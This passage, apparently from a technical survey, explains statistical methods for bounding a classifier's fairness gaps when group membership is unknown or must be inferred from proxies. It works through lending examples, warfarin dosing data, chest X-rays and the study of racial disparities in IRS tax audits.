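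Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026), in *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*, develop this kind of argument for auditors who have totals for each group but no individual records. In their example, the groups are states. A health insurer publishes how many people in each state it classifies as at risk of diabetes, and government agencies publish how many have the disease. Sabato and Yom-Tov use each group's size, share of positive decisions and share of positive true outcomes to calculate the smallest possible combination of unfairness and error. They measure unfairness as the fraction of people whom the classifier treats differently from a common baseline.

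The method reveals little when two groups make up nearly the whole population. Under equalized odds, each group's approval rate is an average of the same two unknown rates, one for repayers and one for defaulters, weighted by their shares of the group. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another would repay, and the lender approves 55% of the first group and 45% of the second. Approving 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups would produce exactly these figures. A third group in which 60% would repay should then have an approval rate of 50%. If its actual rate is 40%, the lender must be violating equalized odds. A car lender's auditor has no approval or repayment totals by race, so the method would suit an audit that has totals for each group, such as one comparing regions.

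### Three or more groups

With more than two groups, the bounds become harder to compute. The possible combinations of demographic disparities form a **convex** set, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its members, so linear programming can trace its exact outline. The possible combinations of true positive rates do not form a convex set, so this method cannot trace their exact outline.

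Suppose a lender approves 80% of all repayers and the data contain no information about how the repayers divide among three groups. True positive rates of 100%, 0% and 0% are possible if the first group contains 80% of the repayers, and rates of 0%, 100% and 0% are possible if the second group does. But the halfway point between them, 50%, 50% and 0%, is impossible, because the overall rate is an average of the group rates and cannot exceed the highest of them.

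For a single gap between two groups, the possible values still form an unbroken interval, so its two endpoints describe it completely. Three groups require reporting two gaps together, and the set of possible pairs can be non-convex. The same can happen with the two gaps in equalized odds, even with only two groups.

Kallus and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the number of repayers in each group, which makes the denominators constant and allows linear programming to find the extremes. In the running example, if 70 members of a and 60 members of b would repay, the equal opportunity gap must lie between −33 and +75 points. An auditor who knew the groups' repayment rates from another source would need only this calculation. Otherwise, the auditor has to repeat it for many different splits of the repayers and keep the most extreme result in each direction. The resulting region is the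 smallest convex set containing the true one, so it may include some impossible combinations.

Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Identification in Moment Models with Incomplete Data*, avoid this search by first bounding a set of auxiliary quantities whose possible values do form a convex set, then converting these into gaps. In the lending example, these quantities could be the numbers of approved and rejected repayers in each group. They prove that the possible combinations of gaps form a single connected set, and give a formula for the gap between any two groups, however many others there are. The formula in Proposition 8 covers only two groups, so an auditor with more has to compare each one with all the rest combined. They also give an algorithm for several gaps at once, which was faster than linear programming on data from Kallus and colleagues' study. For demographic disparities,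 it could be more than 15,000 times faster than the original method.

Other work on combining datasets has not yet covered equal opportunity or predictive value gaps. *Beyond Internal Data* calculates only demographic disparity and the selection-rate ratio, and leaves other measures to future research.

### Warfarin doses

Kallus and colleagues could not test these bounds on their mortgage records, which lack data on defaults, so they used the warfarin data. Physicians had found the right dose for each of the 4,891 patients by adjusting it over several weeks. The true outcome is positive if that dose exceeds 35 mg a week. The researchers then fitted a linear regression to predict the dose from everything else on record, including age, weight, other illnesses, medicines and genes. The decision is positive if the predicted dose exceeds 35 mg a week.

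They split the patients at random into two halves, one serving as the primary dataset and the other as the auxiliary one. As proxies they used variants of two genes (CYP2C9 and VKORC1), the patients' current medicines, or both:

| True positive rate compared with all other patients | Genes | Medicines | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian patients | Lower | — | Lower |
| Black patients | Unclear | Unclear | Higher |
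| White patients | Unclear | Unclear | — |

The dashes mark comparisons for which Kallus and colleagues state no clear direction. The result for Black patients holds at the 95% confidence level. When the researchers jointly calculated the gaps between white patients and every other group, the genetic data were enough to show a higher rate for white patients than for Asian patients. Adding the medication data also gave a good idea of the size of that gap.

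Black patients do better than all other patients combined, but even with both proxies, the comparison with white patients alone remains open. Suppose that, among patients who need a high dose, the formula recommends one to 70% of white patients, 65% of Black patients and 20% of Asian patients, and that white patients in this group outnumber Asian patients four to one. The rate for white and Asian patients together is then 60%, so Black patients do better than the combined group but worse than white patients. If the rate for white patients were just below 65%, Black patients would do better than both groups.

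The genes narrow the range more than county and income did for mortgages because they predict both race and dose. They are so closely related to race that the research consortium behind the data recommended using race to fill in missing genetic results. If almost no one with a certain variant needs a high dose, which of those people are Asian hardly affects the true positive rates. The study also avoided two problems a lender's auditor would face, because both halves of its data came from the same patients and the researchers knew the true outcome for all of them.

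### Working from predicted labels

To use Proposition 8, an auditor needs the group probabilities, and the probabilities of each decision and outcome, at every value of the proxies. This is manageable when the proxy is one of a few hundred counties, but not feasible when it is an image such as an X-ray, because no two are the same. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2023), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, instead use a model that predicts each person's group. Whoever trains the model tells the auditor how many people it wrongly puts in each group. The only other data the auditor needs are each person's predicted group, decision and outcome.

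Suppose that nₐ repayers have the label a and that the lender approves a share tₐ of them, with n_b and t_b for the label b. Let wₐ be the number of people wrongly labelled a, whatever their outcome, and w_b the number wrongly labelled b. The true gap is largest if all the mistakes concern repayers, the people wrongly labelled a are all rejected, and those wrongly labelled b are all approved. It is then

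(nₐtₐ + w_b) / (nₐ − wₐ + w_b) − (n_bt_b − w_b) / (n_b + wₐ − w_b)

The smallest gap comes from the opposite case, where the people wrongly labelled a are all approved and those wrongly labelled b all rejected:

(nₐtₐ − wₐ) / (nₐ − wₐ + w_b) − (n_bt_b + wₐ) / (n_b + wₐ − w_b)

The worst-case violation is whichever of the two is further from zero. The same formulas bound the gap in approval rates among defaulters.

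In the lending example with neighbourhoods that are 95% and 5% group a, labelling everyone by the majority group where they live mislabels five people in each neighbourhood. By these labels, the lender approves 81% of the repayers in a and 40% of those in b, a gap of 41 points. The formulas give a true gap between 25 and 57.5 points, so the worst-case violation is 57.5. Among defaulters, the worst case is 61 points. The two worst cases cannot both occur, because the same ten mislabelled people would have to be repayers in one and defaulters in the other.

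The formulas assume that the mislabelled people could all be approved or all be rejected. Among the repayers labelled a, this requires at least wₐ approved people and at least wₐ rejected ones, and similarly for the label b. For the defaulters' bound, the same must hold among defaulters. An auditor can check this assumption from the available data, but cannot check conditional independence that way. The assumption fails in the original running example, where 30 people in each neighbourhood have the wrong label but the lender rejects only 15 repayers in the high-income one. It also failed in one of Bharti and colleagues' tests, on public health insurance in California. Their model for predicting coverage made so few false positives that they could not bound the gap in false positives, even though the predictions of sex were very accurate. Lenders approve few future defaulters, so an auditor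 using predicted race could easily have the same difficulty.

The range of 25 to 57.5 matches the one Proposition 8 gave for these neighbourhoods, because using the predicted label as the only proxy in Proposition 8 leads to Bharti and colleagues' formulas whenever their assumption holds. If that assumption fails, an auditor can still use Proposition 8 with the same label. However, reducing surnames and addresses to one label discards the difference between a person who is 55% likely to belong to b and one who is 99% likely. An auditor who has reliable probabilities for each proxy value will get a range at least as narrow as the one from the label alone.

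### Changing the model to reduce the worst case

Bharti and colleagues also show how a developer can lower the worst-case violation. Changing decisions can move the range of possible gaps but cannot narrow it, because it does not correct any labels. The worst case is smallest when the range is centred on zero.

If the predictor makes the same number of mistakes in each direction, the developer achieves this by equalising the rates between the labelled groups. In the example with five wrong labels in each neighbourhood, approving 65% of repayers with either label would give a range from −16 to +16 points and cut the worst-case violation from 57.5 points to 16.

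If the mistakes are unbalanced, the worst-case gap is smallest when the labelled groups have different approval rates. Suppose that ten people are wrongly labelled a and no one is wrongly labelled b. If 65% of the repayers with each label are approved, the true gap could be anywhere from −11 to +20 points. Approving about 63% of the repayers labelled a and 68% of those labelled b would centre the range on zero and limit the gap to about 15.5 points in either direction.

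The method starts from a finished model and changes some of its decisions at random. It sets four probabilities of a positive decision, one for each combination of predicted group and original decision. A linear program chooses these probabilities to lose as little accuracy as possible while keeping the range centred for both repayers and defaulters.

Bharti and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, using one model to detect abnormal conditions and another to predict the patient's sex. The sex predictor was wrong for only 2.3% of patients, but it made about twice as many mistakes in one direction as in the other. Before the adjustment, they could guarantee that the true positive rates of men and women differed by no more than about 10 points. Afterwards the limit was 6 points, with a small loss of accuracy. Equalising the rates between the predicted sexes reduced the limit by less. In a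 simulation where all the predictor's mistakes went in one direction, equalising the rates between predicted groups made the worst-case gap in false positive rates larger than it was for the unadjusted model.

Lowering the worst-case gap does not necessarily reduce the actual gap. In the X-ray test, where the researchers knew the patients' sex, equalising the rates between the predicted sexes gave a smaller true gap than their own method did. They reply that a developer without the real labels could not know this and can control only the worst case. That is a fair defence if the aim is a guarantee, but a developer who wants the smallest likely gap might reasonably choose differently. If a lender used the method, an applicant's chance of a loan would also depend on predicted race, which looks very much like disparate treatment.

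### Many overlapping groups

The limits in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* extend this approach to many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as women, Black patients and Black women. For each group, the auditor measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the true outcomes among people with the predicted label, then adds an allowance for wrong labels:

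min(e, √(m × e))

Here e is the share of people whose group the predictor gets wrong, and m is the model's mean squared error. If 4% of people have the wrong group label and the mean squared error is 0.16, the allowance is 0.04. If the mean squared error is 0.01, the allowance falls to 0.02, because a model that is nearly always right cannot be very wrong about any large group. The auditor doesn't need to assume where the mistakes fall or know the group probabilities for each proxy value.

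On chest X-rays with 14 groups defined by sex and race, the limit on the worst calibration violation for one model was 0.42. Recalibrating that model on the predicted groups lowered the limit to 0.13. Two other models already had limits of 0.11 and 0.12, and adjusting the models barely changed them.

The measure behind these figures adds up a group's errors and divides by the size of the whole population instead of the group's, so the violation for a group can never exceed its share of the population. A model could therefore be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 13% of patients and still meet a limit of 0.13.

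## What covariance signs and a small labelled sample add

If a lender approves members of a more often than their neighbours from b, the weighted estimate is a lower limit on the disparity. An auditor may have good reason to believe this without knowing how much more often. If, within each group, people whose proxies suggest group a are also approved more often, the linear estimate is an upper limit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used this reasoning to show that the US tax agency audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. To check the two directions, they needed a labelled sample, a set of people whose race and audit status were both known.

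### How far each estimate is from the truth

Let M be 1 for members of a and 0 for members of b, and let π be the probability, given the proxies, that an applicant belongs to a. The true disparity D is the slope from a regression of decisions on M, because the slope on a yes-or-no variable is the difference between two averages:

D = Cov(Ŷ, M) / Var(M)

With unlimited data and correct probabilities, the two estimates approach

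weighted = Cov(Ŷ, π) / Var(M)

linear = Cov(Ŷ, π) / Var(π)

The weighted estimate therefore equals the linear one multiplied by Var(π) / Var(M), the share of the variation in group membership that the proxies explain.

Subtracting the weighted estimate from D leaves Cov(Ŷ, M − π) / Var(M). Among people with the same π, a share π belongs to a, so M − π averages zero. Any covariance between decisions and M − π must then arise among people with the same π, which gives

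weighted = D − E[Cov(Ŷ, M | π)] / Var(M)

Chen and colleagues' error formula has the same form but compares people with identical proxies. Grouping people by probability is more practical because few people share both a name and an address.

For the linear estimate, Cov(Ŷ, π) splits into a part within groups and a part between them. Average approval differs by D between the groups, so the part between them is D × Cov(M, π). This equals D × Var(π), because the average of M among people with probability π is π itself. Dividing everything by Var(π) gives

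linear = D + E[Cov(Ŷ, π | M)] / Var(π)

The **within-proxy covariance**, E[Cov(Ŷ, M | π)], is positive if members of a get loans more often than members of b with the same group probability. The **within-group covariance**, E[Cov(Ŷ, π | M)], is positive if, among members of the same group, loans go more often to those whose proxies make membership in a more likely. Conditional independence makes the within-proxy covariance zero, and the exclusion restriction makes the within-group covariance zero if it holds for all the proxies. If both covariances have the same sign, the true disparity lies between the weighted and linear estimates. The linear estimate is the upper limit when both are positive and the lower limit when both are negative.

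Because these formulas are exact, the within-proxy covariance is positive if and only if the true disparity exceeds the weighted estimate. The two datasets cannot confirm that the covariance is positive, but a labelled sample can test it.

### A lender for which the bracket holds and one for which it fails

The table compares the running example with a lender that favours group a by 10 points in each neighbourhood. Both cases have the same group shares in each neighbourhood.

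| | Favours a among neighbours | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| High-income approval rate, a and b | 80% and 70% | 70% and 80% |
| Low-income approval rate, a and b | 30% and 20% | 20% and 30% |
| Approval rate of each neighbourhood | 77% and 23% | 73% and 27% |
| True disparity | 30 points | 10 points |
| Weighted estimate | 21.6 points | 18.4 points |
| Linear estimate | 135 points | 115 points |

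For the lender that favours a, the within-proxy covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.1 points. Dividing by Var(M) = 0.25 gives 8.4, so the weighted estimate is 8.4 points too low. Within each group, approval rates differ by 50 points between the neighbourhoods and π differs by 0.4, so the within-group covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 50 × 0.4 = 4.2 points. Dividing by Var(π) = 0.04 gives an error of 105 points in the linear estimate.

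The bracket from 21.6 to 135 points contains the true disparity, but its upper end is impossible. Without any assumption about signs, the sharp bounds for this lender are −6 and +86. Adding the signs leaves the upper bound at 86 but raises the lower bound to 21.6, which shows that the lender approves group a more often.

In the running example, the lender favours b among neighbours, so the weighted estimate is 8.4 points too high instead of too low. The linear estimate is again 105 points too high. Because both are too high, an auditor who assumed positive signs would report a range that excludes the true disparity. An auditor who knew the correct sign could use the weighted estimate as an upper limit, which would lower the top of the range from +94 points to +18.4 and leave the bottom at −14.

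Better proxies bring the two estimates closer together. Neighbourhood explains only 16% of the variation in group membership here, so the linear estimate is more than six times the weighted one. In the earlier example with two surnames, surname explains about half of the variation, and the linear estimate is only twice the weighted one. When loan officers in that example also distrust the first surname, the weighted estimate is 15 points, the true disparity is 25 and the linear estimate is 30. The true disparity still lies between the two estimates, even though neither conditional independence nor the exclusion restriction holds.

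The two estimates always have the same sign, so a valid bracket shows which group has the advantage. A mistake about the covariances can therefore lead to a confident conclusion that the wrong group has the advantage. The sharp bounds avoid this risk but are much wider.

### Race and tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. Elzayn and colleagues studied its audits using about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 for ordinary audits. They computed each taxpayer's probability of being Black by BISG with first names added, using the census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, as the location. They had the first name, surname and location for 73% of returns and used whatever was available for the rest.

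Matching names and addresses to North Carolina's voter file gave a labelled sample of about 2.5 million taxpayers who had reported their race. Both covariances were positive and statistically significant in this sample (p < 0.01). The positive signs mean that Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same probability of being Black, and that within each racial group, audits increase with that probability.

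The researchers had expected both. Black Americans have lower marriage rates, and unmarried parents may be more likely to be audited over whether they can claim a child. Names and addresses capture such differences only partly. People with distinctively Black names also tend to have lower incomes, even among Black people, and at some income levels audits become more common as income falls.

| Black minus non-Black audit rate (points) | Weighted | Linear |
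|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Did not claim it | 0.10 | 0.18 |

These gaps are large relative to the overall audit rate of about 0.5%. By the weighted estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. The sharp bounds of Kallus and colleagues were too wide to determine which group was audited more often. The ratio of the two overall estimates implies that names and addresses explained about 60% of the variation in who is Black, which is why the bracket is fairly narrow.

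The main weakness is the labelled sample, which covers registered voters in North Carolina whose records matched. The state made reporting race optional in 1993. Elzayn and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble the national population and found similar covariances in six other states. The argument requires only the signs of the covariances, not the size of the gap, to carry over from these voters to the country. But the signs do not hold for every subgroup. Among North Carolina taxpayers who did not claim the credit, the true gap was slightly larger than the linear estimate, so 0.18 may not be an upper limit.

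### Why the gap arose and what the tax agency did

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supports workers with low and moderate incomes. Black taxpayers claim it more often, and claimants face more audits, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the overall gap in the study's main breakdown. Between 70% and 73% comes from different audit rates among claimants. (Other ways of dividing up the gap put this share anywhere from 32% to 83%.)

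Computers select most of these audits without knowing anyone's race. To find out why the selection still differed by race, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits that the IRS had carried out on randomly selected taxpayers. These thorough audits show how much tax people really underreport, including people whom the ordinary process would never have selected. The researchers then simulated different rules for choosing which EITC claimants to audit, keeping the number of audits fixed:

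| Who faces an audit | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

These are weighted estimates, but the linear ones show the same pattern. The gap arises largely because the IRS looked for overclaimed credits instead of all underreported tax. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer isn't entitled to claim, an error that is more common on Black claimants' returns. The largest amounts of underreported tax come from people who hide business income, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Their returns also cost about $370 each to audit, compared with $23 for other EITC returns.

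The IRS (2023) told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee in a September 2023 letter that its own work had validated the study's general findings. It promised far fewer audits focused on credits, and had already changed how its risk scores use information about where children live. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) later reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the IRS had started 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal year 2024, 53% fewer than the year before. The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model and designed two pilot schemes, one of which selects returns by business expenses, as the study's findings suggested.

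Fewer audits shrink the gap in percentage points, but Black claimants can still face several times the audit rate of others unless the IRS also changes how it selects claimants for audit. As of May 2025, the IRS had no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, although it agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* (2024) had warned that budget cuts could derail the effort.

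IRS officials told the inspector general that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk. That is a standard of the same kind as equal opportunity, because it compares people whose true outcomes are alike. TIGTA found it unclear how the IRS would measure noncompliance by race. The audit study shows one way, by combining ordinary and random audits through Bayes' rule:

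P(audit | group, amount) = P(amount | audit, group) × P(audit | group) / P(amount | group)

Here "amount" means underreported tax. Ordinary audits give its distribution among audited taxpayers, random audits give its distribution among all taxpayers, and the race probabilities are used to split both distributions by group. At every level of underreporting, the estimated audit rate was higher for Black claimants.

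### Equal opportunity and other measures

In their 2023 paper on probabilistic protected features, Elzayn and colleagues extended the bracket to any gap that compares averages between two groups, including gaps among people who meet some condition. For the equal opportunity gap, the auditor computes the weighted estimate, the linear estimate and both covariances among repayers only. For the positive predictive value gap, the auditor computes them among approved applicants only, with repayment in place of the decision.

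The group probabilities must then be correct among repayers, not just among all applicants. Census tables do not provide such probabilities, but an auditor can correct the existing ones by regressing true group on predicted probability among labelled repayers. For predictive values, the auditor must repeat the correction whenever the lender changes its model, because the new model approves a different set of applicants.

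Suppose a labelled sample in the running example shows that group a makes up 70% of repayers in the high-income neighbourhood and 30% in the low-income one. The lender approves 81% of repayers in the first and 40% in the second. The weighted estimate of the equal opportunity gap is then 16 points, and the linear estimate is 103. If both covariances are positive, the gap is at least 16 points. The linear estimate is again impossibly high, so the upper limit is 76 points, the sharp bound for these shares.

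Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on the voter files from six southern states where the bounds of Kallus and colleagues had run from about −50 to +50 points. They used the true race of only 1,500 of the 150,000 voters in each state, to check the covariance signs. They then bounded the gaps between Black and other voters in predicted turnout, true positive rates and false positive rates. Allowing for sampling error, their bounds always contained the true gap and almost always showed its direction. They were on average 3.8 times, and up to 5.5 times, narrower than those of Kallus and colleagues.

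That comparison overstates the bracket's value, because the 1,500 voters were a random sample, and an auditor with a random labelled sample can compare the groups in it directly. If a quarter of them are Black and the model predicts that half of each group will vote, the margin of error for the gap is about plus or minus 6 points. That range is 12 points wide, whereas a range 3.8 times narrower than −50 to +50 is about 26 points wide. The bracket is more valuable in cases like the tax study, where the labelled people differ from everyone else and the auditor trusts their data for the covariance signs but not for the size of the gap.

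A developer can also enforce the covariance signs during training. Elzayn and colleagues trained models on the Florida data, requiring both covariances to be positive among labelled voters and the linear estimate to stay below a chosen limit among all voters. They also trained versions with the signs reversed and kept the more accurate model. Across three measures and four limits from 4 to 10 points, the average true gap on new data stayed within the limit in all 12 cases. Training on the labelled voters alone never kept it within the limit, and the two other methods they tried did so in only one case between them. Their method sometimes reduced accuracy noticeably, especially when it limited the gap in false positive rates.

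### How many labels a direct estimate needs

A representative labelled sample makes every measure identifiable, leaving only sampling error. The margin of error depends on how many labelled people from the smaller group meet the measure's condition. Suppose b makes up 10% of applicants, and the overall shares of approvals and repayers match the running example. A labelled sample of 1,000 applicants would then include about 100 members of b for estimating demographic disparity, but only about 35 for measures restricted to people who would default.

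The following sample sizes give a margin of 5 points either way at the 95% confidence level, if the rates compared are near 50% and the groups have similar shares of repayers and approvals:

| Gap | Applicants it covers | Labelled applicants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic disparity | Everyone | 4,300 |
| Equal opportunity | The 65% who would repay | 6,600 |
| Positive predictive value | The 50% with an approval | 8,500 |
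| True negative rate | The 35% who would default | 12,200 |
| True negative rate, if only 5% would default | The 5% who would default | 85,000 |

An auditor who checks equalized odds must plan for the larger of the two samples needed to estimate the error rates. Oversampling people who are likely to belong to b, then weighting the results to correct for it, can reduce the required sample sizes.

Race probabilities for the unlabelled applicants can also make an estimate from a small labelled sample more precise. The auditor computes the weighted estimate for all applicants, measures its error among the labelled ones and subtracts that error. In the running example, the weighted estimate is 18.4 points. From a random labelled sample, the auditor would find that this is about 8.4 points too high, which gives a corrected estimate of about 10. The correction works however poor the proxy is, but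 the gain in precision depends on the proxy. The margin of error is roughly proportional to the square root of the share of variation in group membership that the proxy leaves unexplained. The neighbourhoods in the running example would reduce it by only 8%. Probabilities as informative as those in the tax study would reduce it by about 37%, as much as having 2.5 times as many labels.

### When people choose whether to answer

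Labelled samples are rarely random, because people can usually decline to answer. Elzayn and colleagues describe how Meta worked with the survey company YouGov to ask users to volunteer their race.

Selective answers bias the measured gap most when they depend on both group and decision. Suppose that, in the running example, 20% of rejected members of a state their group, while 40% of all other applicants do. The respondents then include 22 approved and 9 rejected members of a, and 18 approved and 22 rejected members of b. Their approval rates are 71% for a and 45% for b, a gap of 26 points, while the true gap is 10 points.

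The same pattern reverses the sign of the within-proxy covariance. Among respondents in the high-income neighbourhood, the approval rate is 82% for a and 80% for b. In the low-income neighbourhood, it is 33% for a and 30% for b. The lender appears to favour a within each neighbourhood, although it in fact favours b. An auditor would therefore treat the weighted estimate of 18.4 as a lower limit, when it is an upper limit.

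Weighting the respondents so that approvals and rejections have their true shares does not solve this, and the gap stays at about 27 points. However, the weighted sample contains 84 members of a for every 116 of b, while the census tables imply equal numbers. This mismatch shows that something is wrong with the sample, but not which applicants are missing. A sample can also match the census and still be misleading.

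### Proxies trained to have balanced errors

An organisation with labelled data can use it to build a better proxy for others that have none. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, train a proxy whose errors cancel out within the sets of people that a fairness measure compares, even if it predicts individuals' groups poorly.

In the running example, the probabilities among the 100 approved applicants add up to 59.2 members of a, when there are really 55. Suppose a trained proxy lowers the probability of every approved applicant by 4.2 points, from 70% to 65.8% or from 30% to 25.8%, and raises that of every rejected applicant by the same amount. The probabilities then add up to 55 among approved applicants and 45 among rejected ones, and the weighted estimate gives the true disparity of 10 points. The proxy is still wrong within each neighbourhood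 (group a makes up 67.1% of approved applicants in the high-income neighbourhood, not 65.8%), but these errors don't affect the estimate because they cancel out across all approved applicants.

A proxy balanced for one lender's decisions may fail for another's. Diana and colleagues therefore require it to be **multiaccurate**, meaning that its errors must average zero over many sets at once, one for each model that a later user might train. For demographic parity, each set contains the people whom one model approves. For equal error rates, each set contains the people about whom one model is wrong:

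Σ (Mᵢ − M̂ᵢ) × 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] = 0 for every model h

Here M̂ is the proxy, the sum runs over the labelled people, and the bracketed term is 1 if the model's prediction for a person is wrong and 0 otherwise. The proxy's predictions must also sum to the true size of the group. The training algorithm alternates between searching for the model on which the proxy's errors are most unbalanced and adjusting the proxy to correct them.

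The true probability of group membership given all of a model's inputs is always a perfect proxy for measuring demographic parity, but it is guaranteed to work for error rates only under conditional independence. Without that assumption, the set of proxies available to the algorithm may not include a suitable one.

Diana and colleagues tested simple linear proxies on census data from New York State. In one task, models predicted whether each of about 101,000 people earned more than $50,000, with the aim of equal error rates for white and non-white people. Models trained with the proxy had an error gap about 0.3 percentage points larger than models trained with people's true race, and an overall error rate about 1 point higher. For age, the proxy worked almost as well as the true data. In some other tasks, models trained with the proxy violated the intended limits, but the researchers could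 detect each failure during training.

These datasets contained tens of thousands of labelled people, many more than most auditors could obtain. The sample size that guarantees a good proxy also rises steeply as the smallest group shrinks. In the bound Diana and colleagues prove, halving that group's share can multiply the required number by 32, although a smaller sample may be enough in practice. The guarantee covers only the kinds of model for which the organisation trained the proxy. It would not cover a loan officer who overrules the model for reasons the data do not record.

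## When the datasets cover different people

The ranges in the last three sections assume that the census tables describe the loan applicants and that the auditor knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In practice, census tables describe residents, most of whom never apply, and lenders learn about repayment only from borrowers. If applicants differ from residents, the true disparity can lie outside these ranges. If repayment is unknown for rejected applicants, the equal opportunity gap is undetermined even when the files record everyone's group.

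### What must carry over from residents to applicants

Kallus and colleagues note that their bounds only require each group's share at a given proxy value, P(A | Z), to be the same in both datasets, so applicants can be spread over neighbourhoods differently from residents. Suppose that, in the running example, the high-income neighbourhood has 1,000 residents and the low-income one has 3,000, but each still supplies 100 applicants. The auditor can take each neighbourhood's group shares from the census and the number of applicants from the lender's files. The census would give the wrong overall group shares, because group a makes up 40% of these residents but 50% of the applicants.

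The shares fail to carry over when neighbours from different groups apply at different rates. By Bayes' rule, at each proxy value,

odds of a among applicants = odds of a among residents × (application rate of a / application rate of b)

Suppose that people who have recently moved apply for more car loans, and that newcomers to a neighbourhood often belong to the group that is in the minority there:

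| | High-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|
| Residents from a | 850 | 150 |
| Residents from b | 150 | 850 |
| Applicants from a | 70 | 30 |
| Applicants from b | 30 | 70 |
| Share of a among residents | 85% | 15% |
| Share of a among applicants | 70% | 30% |

The applicants are the same as in the running example, so the true disparity is still 10 points, but the auditor sees only the residents' shares. With these, the weighted estimate is 32 points instead of 18, and the bounds on the disparity run from +16 to +76, which excludes the true value. With the correct shares, the bounds would run from −14 to +94, so using the residents' shares also makes the auditor too confident that the lender favours group a.

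The auditor cannot detect this error from the two datasets, because any group shares are compatible with any approval rates. The auditor can see whether residents and applicants are distributed differently over neighbourhoods, but that difference is harmless.

An auditor can allow for the error by assuming a limit on the ratio of the groups' application rates. If members of either group might be up to 2.5 times as likely to apply as their neighbours from the other group, the share of group a could be from 69% to 93% among high-income applicants and from 7% to 31% among low-income applicants. The disparity could then be from −15 to +100 points.

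An outdated census causes exactly the same error in the auditor's figures as selective applications do. This happens, for example, if the high-income neighbourhood was 85% group a at the time of the census and is 70% group a now.

For a study population that is only part of the country, McCartan and colleagues recommend starting BISG from that population's own group shares, if the analyst knows them, and using the census only for the distribution of surnames and addresses within each group. Fisher and colleagues' income-adjusted shares for mortgage applicants were an approximate correction of this kind. The correction works if some groups apply more often than others but, within each group, the chance of applying does not depend on surname or address. It would not help in the example above, because each group already makes up half of both residents and applicants. The address distribution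 differs within the group, with 85% of group a's residents but only 70% of its applicants living in the high-income neighbourhood.

### Surnames that cluster within a racial group

BISG can also return the wrong group shares even when the census tables are accurate, because it assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each race. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, give the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common. Across the river in Manhattan, Asian residents are much more likely to have Chinese surnames. The census counts both populations as Asian, so BISG uses the same mix of Asian surnames for both places. Some white Americans also have surnames such as Park, so BISG underestimates the chance that someone in Fort Lee with such a surname is Asian.

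Greengard and Gelman isolated this problem by calculating every BISG input from Florida's 2020 voter file and testing the predictions on the same voters, so only the independence assumption could cause errors. BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least 25% in nearly half of counties. It underestimated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties, and by at least 25% in 40% of counties.

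Across the state, however, the Hispanic total was 1.9% too high and the Asian and Pacific Islander total only 0.6% too low. Overestimates in a few counties offset the underestimates elsewhere. An auditor who checked the probabilities against state totals would find nothing wrong, even if the lender's customers lived mainly in the counties with large errors.

As a remedy, Greengard and Gelman propose **raking**, which rescales the BISG estimates until they match known totals. For registered voters, they took the number of voters with each surname in each county from the voter file and the racial make-up of the state's voters from a government survey. In Florida in 2020, the mean absolute error was 4% with raking and 10% with BISG. In North Carolina, the errors were 3% and 7%.

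For an individual, raking is equivalent to BISG with different starting shares for each race, because the adjustment for a surname in a county is the same for every race and cancels out of the probabilities. Raking corrects the overall racial totals but cannot account for Korean surnames being unusually common in Fort Lee. The test also favoured raking, because the researchers sampled the voters to match the survey totals that the method used. A car lender knows how many applicants have each surname in each county, but has no such survey of its applicants' race.

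### Twenty-five thousand simulated audits

In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues tested bounds using datasets that disagree. As in the earlier bank example, the simulated populations have three yes-or-no variables (savings, occupation and ethnicity), and only occupation appears in both the bank's table and the public one. They drew 1,000 populations at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating sets of probabilities that add up to one, and gave each a randomly drawn lending model. They paired each population with 25 sets of tables, one that matched it and 24 distorted, making 25,000 audits.

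With three such variables, the tables leave two numbers free. The researchers tried 100 values of each and kept the combinations that gave a valid population. An average of about 6,000 combinations per audit did, and the researchers calculated demographic disparity and the selection-rate ratio for each.

The range contained the true value in every audit, whether or not the tables matched. Its average width was 57 points for demographic disparity and 1.83 for the ratio, and these widths hardly changed as the tables diverged.

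This is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. Ramineni and colleagues measured the mismatch by how much the distribution of occupations differed between the tables. Their method takes only the distribution of savings within each occupation from the bank, so the two occupation distributions don't need to agree. If a distortion leaves that savings distribution and the public table correct, the true population is always among those that fit the data, however large the mismatch. This is the harmless difference described at the start of this section. The test would have been harder if ethnic groups within the same occupation had applied for loans at different rates.

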